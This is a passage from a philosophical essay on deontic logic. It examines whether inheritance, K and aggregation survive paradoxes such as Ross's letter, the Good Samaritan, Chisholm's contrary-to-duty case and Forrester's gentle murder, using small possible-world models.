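So it ought to be the case that someone has robbed Smith. This inference drops part of a duty, whereas Ross's adds an alternative to one. Given replacement of equivalents, the two moves have the same strength, so one cannot consistently accept the first and reject the second. Hansen derives Ross's formula by dropping a conjunct: p is equivalent to (p∨q)∧p, so a duty to post the letter, Op, is also O((p∨q)∧p), and dropping the second conjunct leaves O(p∨q). Conversely, p is equivalent to (p∧q)∨p, so adding p as an alternative in O(p∧q)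 gives Op.

The story also prohibits robbing Smith (O¬r). With inheritance, O(h∧r) gives Or, which contradicts O¬r under the no-conflict axiom. Since ¬r implies ¬(h∧r), inheritance also takes us from O¬r to O¬(h∧r), which prohibits helping Smith after a robbery.

One might hope that giving up inheritance would dispose of all this, but there is another route to trouble that does not use it:

1. O¬r, a premise.
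2. O(h∧r), a premise.
3. O(¬r∧(h∧r)), from 1 and 2 by aggregation.
4. O⊥, from 3 by replacement, since nobody can both have and not have robbed Smith.

Ruling out impossible duties makes the premises inconsistent. A logic that gives up inheritance but keeps aggregation and ¬O⊥ therefore still cannot describe the story consistently, although it no longer derives a duty to rob Smith from O(h∧r) alone.

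K does not cause this problem either, as a model with three worlds shows. In the first world there is no robbery, in the second Jones helps Smith after a robbery, and in the third Jones leaves him in the road after one. The only obligatory propositions are the one true only in the first world and the one true only in the second. Then O¬r and O(h∧r) are both true and Or is false. These obligations have the same pattern as those in the model for the conflicting promises to Jane and her brother, so K holds, along with the no-conflict axiom and ¬O⊥. The Good Samaritan premises are thus consistent with replacement, K and both consistency axioms, but adding either inheritance or aggregation would produce a contradiction.

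This is awkward for Hansson, who blames the paradox on inheritance but counts aggregation among the more plausible principles of deontic logic. He restricts O to actions and to one appraisal of one situation, so he could reply that a robbery someone else has already committed doesn't belong in a statement of what Jones ought to do. But once r is outside the operator, inheritance no longer gives Or either. If we need to retranslate the sentence anyway to avoid the problem with aggregation, the Good Samaritan is weak evidence against inheritance.

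Hector-Neri Castañeda and James Tomberlin both defended inheritance along these lines in 1981. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that the puzzle is about conditional duty, so inheritance is not its source. The robbery is the circumstance in which Jones has a duty, and the duty is only to help. If we write this as r→Oh, we can derive Oh from r, but nothing follows about whether there ought to have been a robbery.

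English grammar does not settle which translation is right. Fox, in *The Good Samaritan and the Hygienic Cook*, warns against analysing "You must help a robbed man" without looking at other sentences of the same form. "You must wear a fastened seat belt", for instance, does seem to imply that your belt must be fastened. The difference is that we take the robbery as given, whereas fastening the belt is part of what you have to do.

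### The knower

Lennart Åqvist's paradox of 1967 resists this retranslation. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation (Åqvist 1967)*, a robbery is in progress at a bank, and Jones, the guard, ought to know about it. Let r be "there is a robbery at the bank" and k "Jones knows that there is a robbery at the bank":

1. k→r is a theorem of the logic of knowledge, since nobody can know what is false.
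2. Ok→Or, from 1 by inheritance.

So there ought to be a robbery at the bank. In Hansson's version, a police officer ought to know that Smith robbed Jones, from which it follows that Smith ought to rob Jones. This wording sounds even worse than the formula, because it turns the officer's duty into a duty for Smith.

With the Good Samaritan, we could leave h inside the operator and take r out. Here r is part of what Jones ought to know, so taking it out leaves no sentence about the guard alone that could express his duty. Making the duty conditional doesn't help, because r→Ok and r still give Ok, and inheritance then gives Or. *Good samaritans and Castañeda's system of deontic logic* (1986) therefore tests Castañeda's system on the knower as a strengthened version of the Good Samaritan.

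Since k→r is not a tautology of propositional logic, one could try to block the paradox by limiting inheritance to propositional consequences. But k is equivalent to k∧r in the logic of knowledge, so replacement turns Ok into O(k∧r), and propositional inheritance still gives Or. Replacement would have to be limited in the same way. Li, in *The Logic of Epistemic Obligation and Two-dimensional Semantics*, takes the paradox to show that one cannot simply combine SDL with a standard logic of knowledge, and turns instead to two-dimensional semantics, which evaluates a sentence at a pair of worlds.

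Aggregation is a problem again. If there ought not to be a robbery, O¬r and Ok combine into O(¬r∧k), which is equivalent to O⊥. The retranslation that made the Good Samaritan consistent is not available here, so anyone who wants to keep both duties has to give up aggregation, accept impossible duties, or say that the two sentences concern different times or different sets of options. On the last view, O¬r and Ok are never true together. O¬r is true before the robbery begins, and Ok is true once it is under way and can no longer be prevented.

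If we look only at possibilities that are still open, the robbery happens in all of them, so Or is true for the same reason that O⊤ is. It would not be a "real duty" in the sense that requires a duty's content to be unsettled. This seems the best available defence of inheritance here, but it requires accepting that "there ought to be a robbery at the bank" is true.

### Duties that cannot be split

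*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) still groups Ross's letter, the Good Samaritan and the knower together as paradoxes of inheritance. One could dismiss all three as tricks that rely on a pointless disjunction or on an unwelcome fact placed inside the operator. Other counterexamples involve ordinary combinations of things that one person ought to do.

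Ota Weinberger, a legal theorist, supposes that you ought to keep the window closed and play the piano. It does not seem to follow that you ought to play the piano, because playing with the window open may be forbidden. In Hansson's example, you are morally required to take someone's boat without permission and use it to rescue a drowning person. Inheritance implies that you are required to take the boat without permission, although you have no such duty apart from the rescue.

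Examples that support inheritance are just as easy to find. If the door ought to be closed and the light turned on, surely the door ought to be closed. This example is Danielsson's, and it led him to look for a restricted form of inheritance that would keep such inferences. We needed the same step to get from O(t∧l), the duty to visit Tom and deliver Jane's letter, to Ol. Closing the door is worth doing even if nobody turns on the light, but the value of playing the piano depends on the window. The formula O(p∧q) does not represent that difference, so a rule based only on logical form must either allow the inferences about both the door and the piano or block both.

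Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 case of Professor Procrastinate has been more influential than the piano or boat cases. A journal invites Procrastinate to review a book. Nobody is better qualified, and the best outcome is that he accepts (a) and writes the review (w). He can do both, but if he accepted, he would keep putting the task off and the book would go without a review, which is the worst outcome. Procrastinate ought to accept and write, O(a∧w), yet it seems false that he ought to accept, Oa. Inheritance rules out this combination because a∧w entails a.

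Von Fintel cites a similar, older story by Hans Kamp from 1973, in which a man stands below the window of a burning house. Perhaps he ought to tell the girl at the window to jump, and then catch her. But if he is not going to catch her, he certainly ought not to tell her to jump.

If Procrastinate merely lacks a duty to accept, the case conflicts only with inheritance, so a logic without inheritance can describe it. But in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (2019), the intuition is that he ought *not* to accept. O(a∧w) and O¬a then give O⊥ by aggregation, as in the Good Samaritan.

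Linguists who defend inheritance think that the two judgments about Procrastinate rest on different assumptions. In *The best we can (expect to) get?*, von Fintel (2012) argues that we say he ought not to accept because the story has led us to ignore the possibility that he will write the review. When someone says that he ought to accept and write, we consider that possibility again, and it is then true that he ought to accept. Von Fintel's evidence is that the two judgments sound hopeless in one sentence: "Procrastinate ought to accept and write, but he ought not to accept." If both were true in the same context, we should be able to say so.

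Blumberg and Hawthorne, in *Inheritance*, agree about the evidence but not the explanation. They use "has to", which combines more naturally with "not" than "ought" does, and find it just as bad to say that Procrastinate has to accept and write but doesn't have to accept. Yet in their story he might still write the review, though this is very unlikely, so there is no good reason to ignore that possibility. In another version, he will quite probably write it, but if he accepts and fails to, universities will close and thousands of academics will lose their jobs. It still sounds false to them that he ought to accept, even though his writing the review is too likely for anyone to overlook.

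Other defenders of inheritance say that the standard for ranking worlds changes, not the range of possibilities. Reisinger, in *Saving monotonic modals with ranked ordering sources*, gives the two "oughts" different rankings of priorities. Aaron Bronfman and Janice Dowell made an earlier proposal of this kind. Blumberg and Hawthorne object that, on the ranking that makes declining best, it would be true that Procrastinate ought to do something other than accept and write. They find that very hard to hear as true.

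Their proposal ranks options instead of worlds. When Procrastinate answers the journal, he has two options, to accept or to decline. Over a longer period he has three: accept and write, accept and not write, or decline. "Ought p" is true when every top-ranked option guarantees p, and it presupposes that each option settles whether p is true. Suppose a review by Procrastinate is worth 10, a review by someone else 6, and no review 0, and that he writes only one in ten of the reviews he accepts. Accepting has an expected value of 1 and declining a value of 6, so between the two immediate options he ought to decline. Among the three longer-term options, accepting and writing ranks highest, with a value of 10, so he ought to accept and write, and he also ought to accept.

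When the options are just to accept or decline, O(a∧w) has no truth value, because accepting does not settle whether he writes the review. So no single set of options makes O(a∧w) true and Oa false. Blumberg and Hawthorne therefore keep inheritance on the condition that the presuppositions of both sentences hold. They suggest that we normally judge "he ought to accept" by what he can do immediately, since such sentences usually serve as advice. The judgment also changes with context. "He ought to accept and write, so he ought to accept" sounds fine to them, which is hard to explain if inheritance simply fails. Procrastinate therefore seems a weaker counterexample than it first appears, but this defence requires the relevant options to change between one "ought" and the next.

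### Is the result false, or only misleading?

Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen defended inheritance in 1971 by comparing Ross's formula with the ordinary inference from p to p∨q. If you posted the letter, it is true that you posted it or burned it, even if it would be strange to say so. They thought the paradox rested on an elementary confusion. Castañeda's explanation of the strangeness was that nobody who knew that John ought to post the letter would say only that he ought to post it or burn it.

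In von Fintel's fuller version of this explanation, Ross's inference sounds so bad because "You ought to post the letter or burn it" suggests that you may do either. He regards this suggestion as an implicature, something listeners infer from the speaker's choice of words rather than from the truth of the sentence. If only one option were permitted, a helpful speaker would have named just that one.

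Anyone who accepts inheritance has a strong reason not to make this suggestion part of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what would happen with the related principle for permission, P(p∨q)→(Pp∧Pq), which we seem to use when a host says that we may sleep on the sofa-bed or in the guest room:

1. Pp→P(p∨q), from inheritance and the definition of P.
2. P(p∨q)→(Pp∧Pq), the proposed principle.
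3. Pp→Pq, from 1 and 2.

If anything were permitted, everything would be. An implicature does not have this consequence, because it disappears when the speaker cancels it or when the sentence is suitably embedded.

Von Fintel's most convincing test negates the sentence. If Lynn doesn't have to wear a tie or a scarf, then she doesn't have to wear a tie. This inference seems immediately valid, and it is the contrapositive of inheritance: ¬O(p∨q) implies ¬Op. Without inheritance, it should be possible that Lynn doesn't have to wear a tie or a scarf but still has to wear a tie, and it should make sense to tell a guest, "You don't have to bring alcohol, but you have to bring wine." Other tests also support inheritance. For example, one can say that John ought to wear a tie or a scarf and add that the choice is up to him, which suggests that the first part did not already mean that.

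Fabrizio Cariani, who rejects inheritance, offers a counterexample to the implicature account. He finds nothing wrong with doubting that Lynn ought to wear either a tie or a scarf and then adding that in fact she ought to wear a scarf. If the free choice were only an implicature, the doubt should be about the whole disjunctive duty, and the addition should contradict it. Von Fintel replies that "doubt" is a poor test for "ought", since doubting that you ought to go usually means thinking that you ought not to. When the example uses "doesn't have to" instead, the addition is contradictory, as he predicts.

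The evidence from "not" is hard to explain for anyone who gives up inheritance altogether, since they need some other account of why "doesn't have to" is so strong. But free choice can explain only some of the paradoxes. It covers Ross's letter and, because p→q is equivalent to the disjunction ¬p∨q, Prior's formula. "There ought to be a robbery at the bank" does not present a choice, and it does not sound like an understatement of something true. We can also say, without sounding contradictory, that Jones has to help the victim of the robbery but that there didn't have to be a robbery. A defender of inheritance can account for that sentence by keeping the robbery outside Jones's duty, but this is a claim about how to translate the sentence into logic, not about implicature.

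Giving up inheritance also leaves little of von Wright's 1951 logic, as Danielsson (2008) observes in *Alf Ross igen*. Danielsson suspects that this is why so many people have tried to make Ross's formula sound harmless.

### Duties as necessary conditions

Hansen defends inheritance by taking Op to mean that p is necessary for meeting all the demands of some authority or system of norms. If you can't meet all the demands without posting the letter, you also can't meet them without either posting it or burning it. The same goes for Prior's thief, since anyone who must refrain from stealing to meet the demands must also either refrain from stealing or commit adultery. Playing the piano is necessary but not sufficient for meeting a demand to play it with the window closed, so playing with the window open may still be wrong.

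Kanger, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his idea, defines Op as □(d→p), where □ means "necessarily" and d means that all the demands are met. Inheritance follows from this definition, because if q follows logically from p, then □(d→p) implies □(d→q). Alan Ross Anderson instead defines Op as □(¬p→s), where s means that a sanction is due. The two definitions agree if a sanction is due exactly when a demand is unmet.

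Definitions of this kind also yield K and aggregation, so someone who wants to keep inheritance and drop K cannot use Hansen's defence. They could instead let Op mean that p is necessary for meeting at least one demand. Ross's formula is just as harmless on this reading, but K can fail, because two duties may come from different demands and there may be no single demand that requires what follows from both together.

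On Hansen's reading, Procrastinate ought to accept if accepting and writing is among the demands on him. Yet telling him so would be terrible advice, because he will accept and then not write. Defending such derived obligations as harmless therefore means accepting something close to the original complaint about Ross's derived commands, that they cannot direct anyone.

The reading also conflicts with the idea that a duty must be possible to break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives a paradox from this idea, too. On this idea, no theorem is obligatory, because nobody can make a theorem false. But under inheritance any duty implies O⊤, so there can be no duties at all.

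The definition helps less with the Good Samaritan. If the demands forbid robbing Smith and also require that Jones help Smith after a robbery, nobody can meet them all, so d is impossible. Then □(d→p) is true for every p, and everything is obligatory. The second demand is more sensibly read as O(r→h), that Jones must help if there is a robbery, which is met whenever there is no robbery. But by Prior's formula, O¬r already implies both O(r→h) and O(r→¬h), and the latter says that Jones must not help if there is a robbery.

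## Duties that arise from breaking a duty: Chisholm and Forrester

Jones has a duty to help Smith only because someone broke the rule against robbing him. Often the person with the new duty also broke the old one. If you hurt a friend, you should apologise, and a shop that sends the wrong item owes the customer a refund. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations, because they apply when someone has broken another duty. Hilpinen and McNamara point out that a nuclear power plant needs emergency instructions for a crew that has failed to do something it should have done.

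Roderick Chisholm argued in December 1963 that standard deontic logic (SDL) cannot express duties that arise from breaking another duty. His paper in *Analysis* was only four pages long (Ostalé 2014). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits his puzzle and similar ones with establishing deontic logic as a branch of logic separate from normal modal logic.

### Chisholm's four sentences

Chisholm's example has four sentences:

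1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be the case that Jones tells his neighbours he is coming if he goes.
3. If Jones isn't going, he ought not to tell his neighbours that he is.
4. Jones isn't going.

All four sentences could be true together, and none seems to follow from the others. A good translation should preserve both features. Let g be "Jones goes" and let t, which no longer concerns visiting Tom, be "Jones tells his neighbours he is coming". The first sentence becomes Og and the last becomes ¬g. In the conditional sentences, O can govern the whole conditional (wide scope) or only its second half (narrow scope). Chisholm's English suggests wide scope in sentence 2 and narrow scope in sentence 3, but we can also give both the same scope.

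| | Mixed | Wide scope | Narrow scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 2 | O(g→t) | O(g→t) | g→Ot |
| Sentence 3 | ¬g→O¬t | O(¬g→¬t) | ¬g→O¬t |
| Result in SDL | the four sentences are inconsistent | sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 | sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |

The remaining combination, g→Ot with O(¬g→¬t), has both redundancies, so hardly anyone discusses it.

Żełaniec (2017), in *The Challenge of the K-Principle in Deontic Logic (and Well Beyond)*, connects the difference in scope with the philosopher Adolf Reinach's distinction between an unconditional command with a conditional content and a command that comes into force only under a condition. A loan guarantee is an example of wide scope, because the guarantor is bound from the moment of signing, although he has to pay only if the borrower doesn't. Transactions that take effect only once some uncertain event has happened have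 narrow scope. Żełaniec adds that the logician Jerzy Kalinowski doubted whether real norms ever have the form O(p→q). If Kalinowski was right, the mixed and wide-scope versions both mistranslate sentence 2.

### The contradiction, with K and without it

Chisholm derived a contradiction from the mixed version:

1. O(g→t)→(Og→Ot), an instance of K.
2. Ot, from 1, O(g→t) and Og by modus ponens, used twice.
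3. O¬t, from ¬g→O¬t and ¬g by modus ponens.
4. ¬O¬t, from 2 by the no-conflict axiom, which contradicts 3.

Lines 2 and 3 derive an unconditional duty from a conditional one in different ways. In line 2, Jones ought to tell his neighbours because he *ought* to go, which is deontic detachment. In line 3, he ought not to tell them because he *isn't* going, which is factual detachment. With wide scope, deontic detachment is K, and with narrow scope, factual detachment is modus ponens. Nobody wants to give up modus ponens, so K looks like the obvious principle to reject. Żełaniec uses Chisholm's example as evidence against K, which seems to him "flatly wrong", though he allows that a more refined understanding of it might avoid the counterexamples.

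The contradiction does not need K, however:

1. O¬t, from ¬g→O¬t and ¬g by modus ponens.
2. O(g∧¬t), from Og and 1 by aggregation.
3. O¬(g∧¬t), from O(g→t) by replacement of equivalents.
4. ¬O¬(g∧¬t), from 2 by the no-conflict axiom, which contradicts 3.

This derivation doesn't use inheritance either. If we accept inheritance, K and aggregation are equivalent, so it doesn't matter which derivation we choose. But in a logic without inheritance, giving up only one of them leaves the contradiction in place.

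Replacing the no-conflict axiom with ¬O⊥ doesn't help. Like the parent with the phone at the school play, Jones could fulfil any two of his duties, but not all three, so aggregation combines Og, O(g→t) and O¬t into a duty to do something impossible. O⊥ also follows by K without aggregation, because Og and O(g→t) yield Ot, which conflicts with O¬t, from which K gives O⊥.

Line 2 of the derivation without K is strange in itself, because it means that Jones ought to go without telling anyone, which sentence 2 was supposed to rule out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* discusses the same problem using the example of a promise. On Monday you promise to help a friend on Friday, and you will see her on Saturday in any case. You ought to keep the promise, but you won't, and if you don't, you ought to apologise on Saturday. Aggregation then gives you a duty to keep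 the promise *and* apologise for not keeping it. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity.

K alone does not produce the pragmatic oddity. Suppose that you could keep the promise, apologise, do both or do neither, and that the only obligatory propositions are that you keep the promise and that you apologise. K then holds vacuously, because neither duty is equivalent to a conditional whose antecedent is the other, yet you have no duty to do both. Restricting aggregation to compatible duties blocks neither the oddity nor the contradiction, because you can both keep the promise and apologise, and Jones can go without telling his neighbours.

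### A model with inheritance but no aggregation

The mixed version is consistent with inheritance if we give up aggregation, and K along with it. Take three worlds:

- World 1: Jones goes and tells his neighbours he is coming.
- World 2: Jones goes without telling them.
- World 3: Jones stays at home and tells them nothing.

Suppose that, at every world, a proposition is obligatory exactly when it is true at two or more of the three worlds. The obligatory propositions are then {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} and the set of all worlds. Og is true because g is {1,2}, O(g→t) is true because g→t is {1,3}, and O¬t is true because ¬t is {2,3}. All four of Chisholm's sentences are therefore true at world 3, where Jones stays at home.

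Inheritance holds because if a proposition is true at two worlds, anything that follows from it is true at those worlds too. The no-conflict axiom holds because a proposition and its negation can't each be true at most of the worlds. O⊤ and ¬O⊥ also hold. Aggregation fails because Og and O¬t are true but g∧¬t is true only at world 2. K also fails, since t is true only at world 1, which makes Ot false.

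Losing Ot is not a problem in this story, since Jones already has a duty not to tell. But K fails just as easily for someone who has done nothing wrong, as in the model where you had no duty to deliver Tom's letter. So a logic that gives up K to handle broken duties also loses ordinary inferences about people who have broken none.

### Other ways to avoid the contradiction

Dropping the no-conflict axiom removes the contradiction, but we could still derive that Jones ought to tell his neighbours and that he ought not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the original sentences don't seem to describe a dilemma. Jones has made no incompatible promises, and he is failing to take a good course of action that is open to him. The pragmatic oddity also remains, since its derivation never used the no-conflict axiom.

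Another idea is that "ought" has two senses. Ideally Jones ought to tell his neighbours, but actually, given that he isn't going, he ought not to. If we use a separate operator for each sense, both can satisfy K and the no-conflict axiom without producing a contradiction. José Carmo and Andrew Jones developed this idea in detail. But "ought" doesn't seem to change meaning between "you ought to keep your promise" and "you ought to apologise". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also asks which kind of duty should guide action. If both should, you cannot fulfil both in the promise example, where the ideal duty is to keep the promise without apologising and the actual duty is to apologise.

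The encyclopedia suggests instead that these are ordinary duties in force at different times. You ought to keep the promise while you still can, and to apologise once it is settled that you won't. K then holds at each moment. This works well for the promise, where the apology comes a day after the broken appointment, but less well for Jones, who may have to decide whether to phone his neighbours while he could still go. His position is then much like Professor Procrastinate's. It would be best to phone and go, but since he won't go, phoning would only mislead them.

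Timing also helps with Żełaniec's other examples against K, which involve a broken duty but no contradiction. Suppose a child ought to come straight home from school, and if he does, he ought to wash his hands on arrival, but he dawdles. Żełaniec argues that it makes hardly any sense to say he still has a duty to wash his hands on arriving straight from school. But by then he can't come straight home, so he no longer has a duty to, and one of K's premises is missing. In another example, you ought to declare your income and, if you declare it, to pay tax on it. Żełaniec finds it bizarre that someone who hides the income should still have to pay the tax, but I suspect most tax offices would say that he does.

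### What dropping K cannot repair

In the wide-scope version, the duty not to tell is redundant. By inheritance, Og implies O(¬g→¬t), as in Prior's paradox, so sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 whether or not the logic has K. If we drop inheritance and keep K, sentence 3 no longer follows. We can show this by adding a fourth world, in which Jones stays at home but says he is coming, and letting the obligatory propositions be {1}, {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} and {1,3,4}. K holds in this model, and Og and O(g→t) are both true, but O(¬g→¬t) is false because ¬g→¬t is {1,2,3}, which is not on the list.

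Giving up inheritance thus makes sentence 3 independent, but we still can't use it to conclude that Jones, who isn't going, ought not to tell his neighbours that he is. That conclusion doesn't follow from O(¬g→¬t) and ¬g even in SDL. If the only acceptable world is the one where Jones goes and tells them, then all four wide-scope sentences are true at world 3, but Ot is true and O¬t is false. Any inference that is valid in a weaker logic is also valid in SDL, so weakening SDL can't supply the missing one.

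The narrow-scope version does supply it, by modus ponens. But g→Ot now follows from ¬g by propositional logic, so no change to the principles for O can make sentence 2 independent. We also cannot infer from Og and g→Ot that Jones ought to tell his neighbours, because that would require g. Many logicians conclude that conditional duties need a two-place operator, and Loewer and Belzer's *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* begins its account of such operators from Chisholm's paradox.

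### Forrester's gentle murder

James Forrester published a harsher example in 1984. Murder is illegal, but the law treats a violent murder as worse than a gentle one, so anyone who does commit murder ought to do it gently. According to Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, Castañeda called this the deepest paradox of deontic logic. Let m be "Smith murders Jones" and let g now be "Smith murders Jones gently". In Joaquin's reconstruction, Forrester argued as follows:

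1. O¬m, a premise.
2. O(m→g), a premise.
3. m→Og, from 2 by the principle O(p→q)→(p→Oq).
4. m, a premise.
5. Og, from 3 and 4 by modus ponens.
6. g→m, because a gentle murder is a murder.
7. Om, from 5 and 6 by inheritance.
8. ¬O¬m, from 7 by the no-conflict axiom, which contradicts 1.

Joaquin counts the principle in line 3 among the standard principles of deontic logic, but it is not a theorem of SDL, and no sensible deontic logic could include it. O¬m is equivalent to O(m→⊥), so O¬m and the principle together imply m→O⊥. If there are no impossible duties, it follows that Smith does not murder Jones. The same argument works for any duty, so the principle implies that nobody ever breaks a duty.

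Correcting this mistake doesn't resolve the paradox, because we can take m→Og as a premise instead of deriving it. That is a natural translation of "if Smith murders Jones, he ought to do it gently". The rest of the argument is unchanged and relies on inheritance, not on K. Joaquin reports that Forrester himself suspected inheritance might be the source of the problem.

A model with three worlds confirms that K is harmless here. One world has no murder, one has a gentle murder, and one has a violent murder. The only obligatory propositions are that there is no murder and that there is a gentle murder. All the premises are true at both worlds with a murder. K and both consistency axioms hold for the same reason as in the model for the Good Samaritan. But aggregation would again be a problem, because it would combine O¬m and Og into a duty to murder Jones gently without murdering him.

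Chisholm's mixed version and the gentle murder therefore depend on different principles. Suppose that a logic has replacement of equivalents, the no-conflict axiom and ¬O⊥, along with just one of the principles below:

| Principle | Chisholm's mixed version | Gentle murder |
|---|---|---|
| K | inconsistent | consistent |
| Inheritance | consistent | inconsistent |
| Aggregation | inconsistent | inconsistent |

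Anyone who accepts both stories as translated here would have to give up all three principles or allow conflicting or impossible duties. Giving up all three would leave very little of deontic logic, which is a good reason to suspect the translations.

Giving up inheritance causes a problem in Forrester's example. Jacquette (1986) points out in *Forrester's Paradox* that if Smith ought not to murder Jones, he ought not to murder him gently, kindly or with compassion either. The inference from O¬m to O¬g is an instance of inheritance, and it fails in the model with three worlds. In a logic that blocks Forrester's argument by rejecting inheritance altogether, Smith can therefore accept that murder is forbidden but deny that gentle murder is.

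One could instead deny that Smith ever acquires a duty to murder gently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is hard to accept that a wrong someone will commit but can still avoid makes a slightly less horrible wrong obligatory. This is an objection to factual detachment, and it requires a conditional from which the duty does not follow simply by modus ponens. Separating the duties in time helps less here than with the apology, because the gentleness and the murder happen together.

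### Is "gentle murder is murder" a logical truth?

Line 7 of Forrester's argument requires g→m to be a theorem, but it isn't one in propositional logic, where g and m are separate sentence letters. Robinson's *Reply to “Forrester's Paradox”* therefore lists a principle of "adverbial detachment", separately from SDL, among the assumptions behind Forrester's contradiction. This principle lets us infer that Smith murders Jones from the premise that he murders Jones gently.

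Orlandelli examines this assumption with a sequent calculus, a system in which one can search for a proof by working backwards from a claim, breaking it into simpler claims until each is trivial or the search gets stuck. In Orlandelli's calculi the search always ends, so a failed search shows there is no proof. Orlandelli tries to derive a contradiction in SDL from g→m, m→Og, O¬m and m, but the search fails at the step that requires deriving m from g alone.

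A model shows what goes wrong. In the actual world, Smith murders Jones gently, so g and m are both true. In the only acceptable world, g is true but m is false. All four premises are then true in the actual world. g→m is also true there, but inheritance requires it to be true in the acceptable world as well. To complete the proof, Orlandelli has to add g→m as a non-logical axiom. The proof also needs cut, a rule that lets a proof pass through an intermediate result and that proofs in these calculi can normally do without.

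One can avoid the extra axiom by writing "Smith murders Jones gently" as g∧m, where g now means only that Smith acts gently. Inheritance then yields a contradiction, since m follows from g∧m by propositional logic. But Orlandelli objects that this is no longer Forrester's argument, because it doesn't need the premise that gentle murder is murder. Orlandelli concludes that Forrester's argument, with g as a single letter, gives no reason to adopt a logic weaker than SDL.

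This seems too generous to SDL. The model depends on an acceptable world where Smith murders Jones gently without murdering him, which is impossible. The version Orlandelli quotes treats the premise as merely a fact about our world, but it is surely true because of what "gently" and "murder" mean. We can therefore exclude that world, just as the logic of knowledge excludes worlds where the guard knows about a robbery that isn't happening. Orlandelli's analysis identifies an assumption that the usual presentation leaves implicit, but almost everyone will grant it.

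The distinction between a logical truth and a mere fact matters more for Joaquin's objection to inheritance. Joaquin argues that "if Amanda's room is dirty, Amanda cleans it" does not give us "if it is obligatory that the room is dirty, it is obligatory that Amanda cleans it". That is correct, but inheritance applies only to conditionals that are logical truths, and the one about Amanda is at best a fact about her habits. The example is therefore not a counterexample to inheritance.

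### What "gently" applies to

Castañeda and others had answered the Good Samaritan paradox by taking the robbery out of the scope of O. This is harder to do with the murder in Forrester's example, because only "gently" would be left in the scope of O, and "gently" is not a sentence. Forrester thought his example blocked such replies, but Sinnott-Armstrong (1985) gave one in *A Solution to Forrester's Paradox of Gentle Murder*, arguing that the paradox rests on a confusion about scope.

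Donald Davidson's account of adverbs makes such a reply possible. On this account, "Smith murders Jones gently" means that there is an event that is a murder of Jones by Smith and is gentle. We can then put only the last part inside the operator and read the duty as "There is an event that is a murder of Jones by Smith, and it ought to be gentle." Inheritance now yields only what follows from the event's being gentle, so Smith has no duty to murder Jones. This reading also fits what we mean when we tell someone to do a thing gently if he must do it.

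It doesn't fit the semantics of SDL so well. If murder is forbidden, no acceptable world contains a murder. For the murder to be obligatorily gentle, that same event would have to occur in every acceptable world and be gentle there without being a murder. It is hard to believe that the same event could have been a handshake instead of a stabbing. And if the event could only have been a murder, then for it to be gentle in every acceptable world, Jones would have to be murdered in all of them, which brings back the duty to murder him.

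Joaquin, following Castañeda, prefers to apply O to imperatives such as "Stop!" rather than to descriptions of what someone does. The fact that every gentle murder is a murder then implies nothing about which imperatives are in force. But Joaquin also accepts, with Castañeda, that "go and clean your room" entails "clean your room". By the same reasoning, "murder Jones gently" should entail "murder Jones", and the paradox arises again for imperatives.

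As Hilpinen and McNamara explain, contrary-to-duty sentences concern what people should do when things have already gone wrong in some specific way. Smith's duty to be gentle and Jones's duty not to mislead his neighbours are both of this kind. In SDL, O covers only the acceptable worlds, where nothing has gone wrong, so it leaves out the worlds where these duties apply. Weakening the principles that govern O does not give us a way to pick out those worlds.

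## Conflicting duties and direct counterexamples to K

In Chisholm's and Forrester's examples, the difficulty arises after someone breaks a duty, by staying at home or by committing a murder. Duties can also conflict before anyone has broken one. You promised Jones that you would meet him and promised Smith that you wouldn't meet Jones, so you have the duties Oj and O¬j. The no-conflict axiom alone makes these inconsistent, without K, inheritance or aggregation.

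Most conflicts are less direct. In a chapter of the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* by Gabbay, Horty and colleagues, Lou Goble describes Ada, who has promised to take her son to the circus on Friday afternoon but also ought to attend a committee meeting then. She can do either but not both. Neither duty is the negation of the other, so the no-conflict axiom alone doesn't exclude her situation. Goble gives two arguments that exclude it using further principles. The first applies if inheritance covers practical consequences as well as logical ones. Because attending the meeting means missing the circus, Ada then has a duty not to go to the circus, and the no-conflict axiom rules out having both that duty and the duty to go. The second argument uses aggregation to give Ada a duty to do both things, which she can't have if "ought" implies "can".

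### From one conflict to every duty

Someone who thinks that people really do get into such situations could drop the no-conflict axiom. This isn't enough if ¬O⊥ remains, because both aggregation and K derive O⊥ from the two promises. In 1962 E. J. Lemmon proposed giving up the principle that "ought" implies "can", and the no-conflict axiom with it, while keeping aggregation and inheritance. The promises are then consistent, but far too much follows from them:

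1. O(j∧¬j), from Oj and O¬j by aggregation.
2. (j∧¬j)→q is a tautology, whatever q is.
3. Oq, from 1 and 2 by inheritance.

Logicians call this deontic explosion. Because of two careless promises, you ought to burn Tom's letter and you ought not to burn it. Nothing is permitted, since O¬q follows for every q. The same thing happened in the model where no world was acceptable.

The derivation doesn't use K, so one might hope to keep K and give up inheritance. But K causes a similar problem without inheritance or necessitation:

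1. ¬j is equivalent to j→(¬j∧q).
2. O(j→(¬j∧q)), from O¬j and 1 by replacement of equivalents.
3. O(¬j∧q), from 2 and Oj by K.

The equivalence in line 1 holds because the conditional always has the same truth value as ¬j. If you meet Jones, the conditional has a true antecedent and a false consequent, so it is false. If you don't meet him, its antecedent is false, so it is true. We can derive O(j∧q) in the same way by swapping j and ¬j. It follows that you ought to avoid Jones and burn Tom's letter, and that you ought to meet Jones and burn the letter.

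We can compare the principles by counting duties. Suppose the only open questions are whether you meet Jones and whether you give Tom his letter. Then there are four possible worlds and sixteen propositions (sets of worlds). The table shows the fewest propositions that can be obligatory if Oj and O¬j are true. Replacement holds throughout, as it does in every neighbourhood model.

| Further principles | Obligatory propositions | Number |
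|---|---|---|
| none | j and ¬j | 2 |
| Aggregation | j, ¬j and ⊥ | 3 |
| Inheritance | whatever follows from j or from ¬j | 7 |
| K | whatever implies j or implies ¬j | 7 |
| Inheritance and aggregation | everything | 16 |
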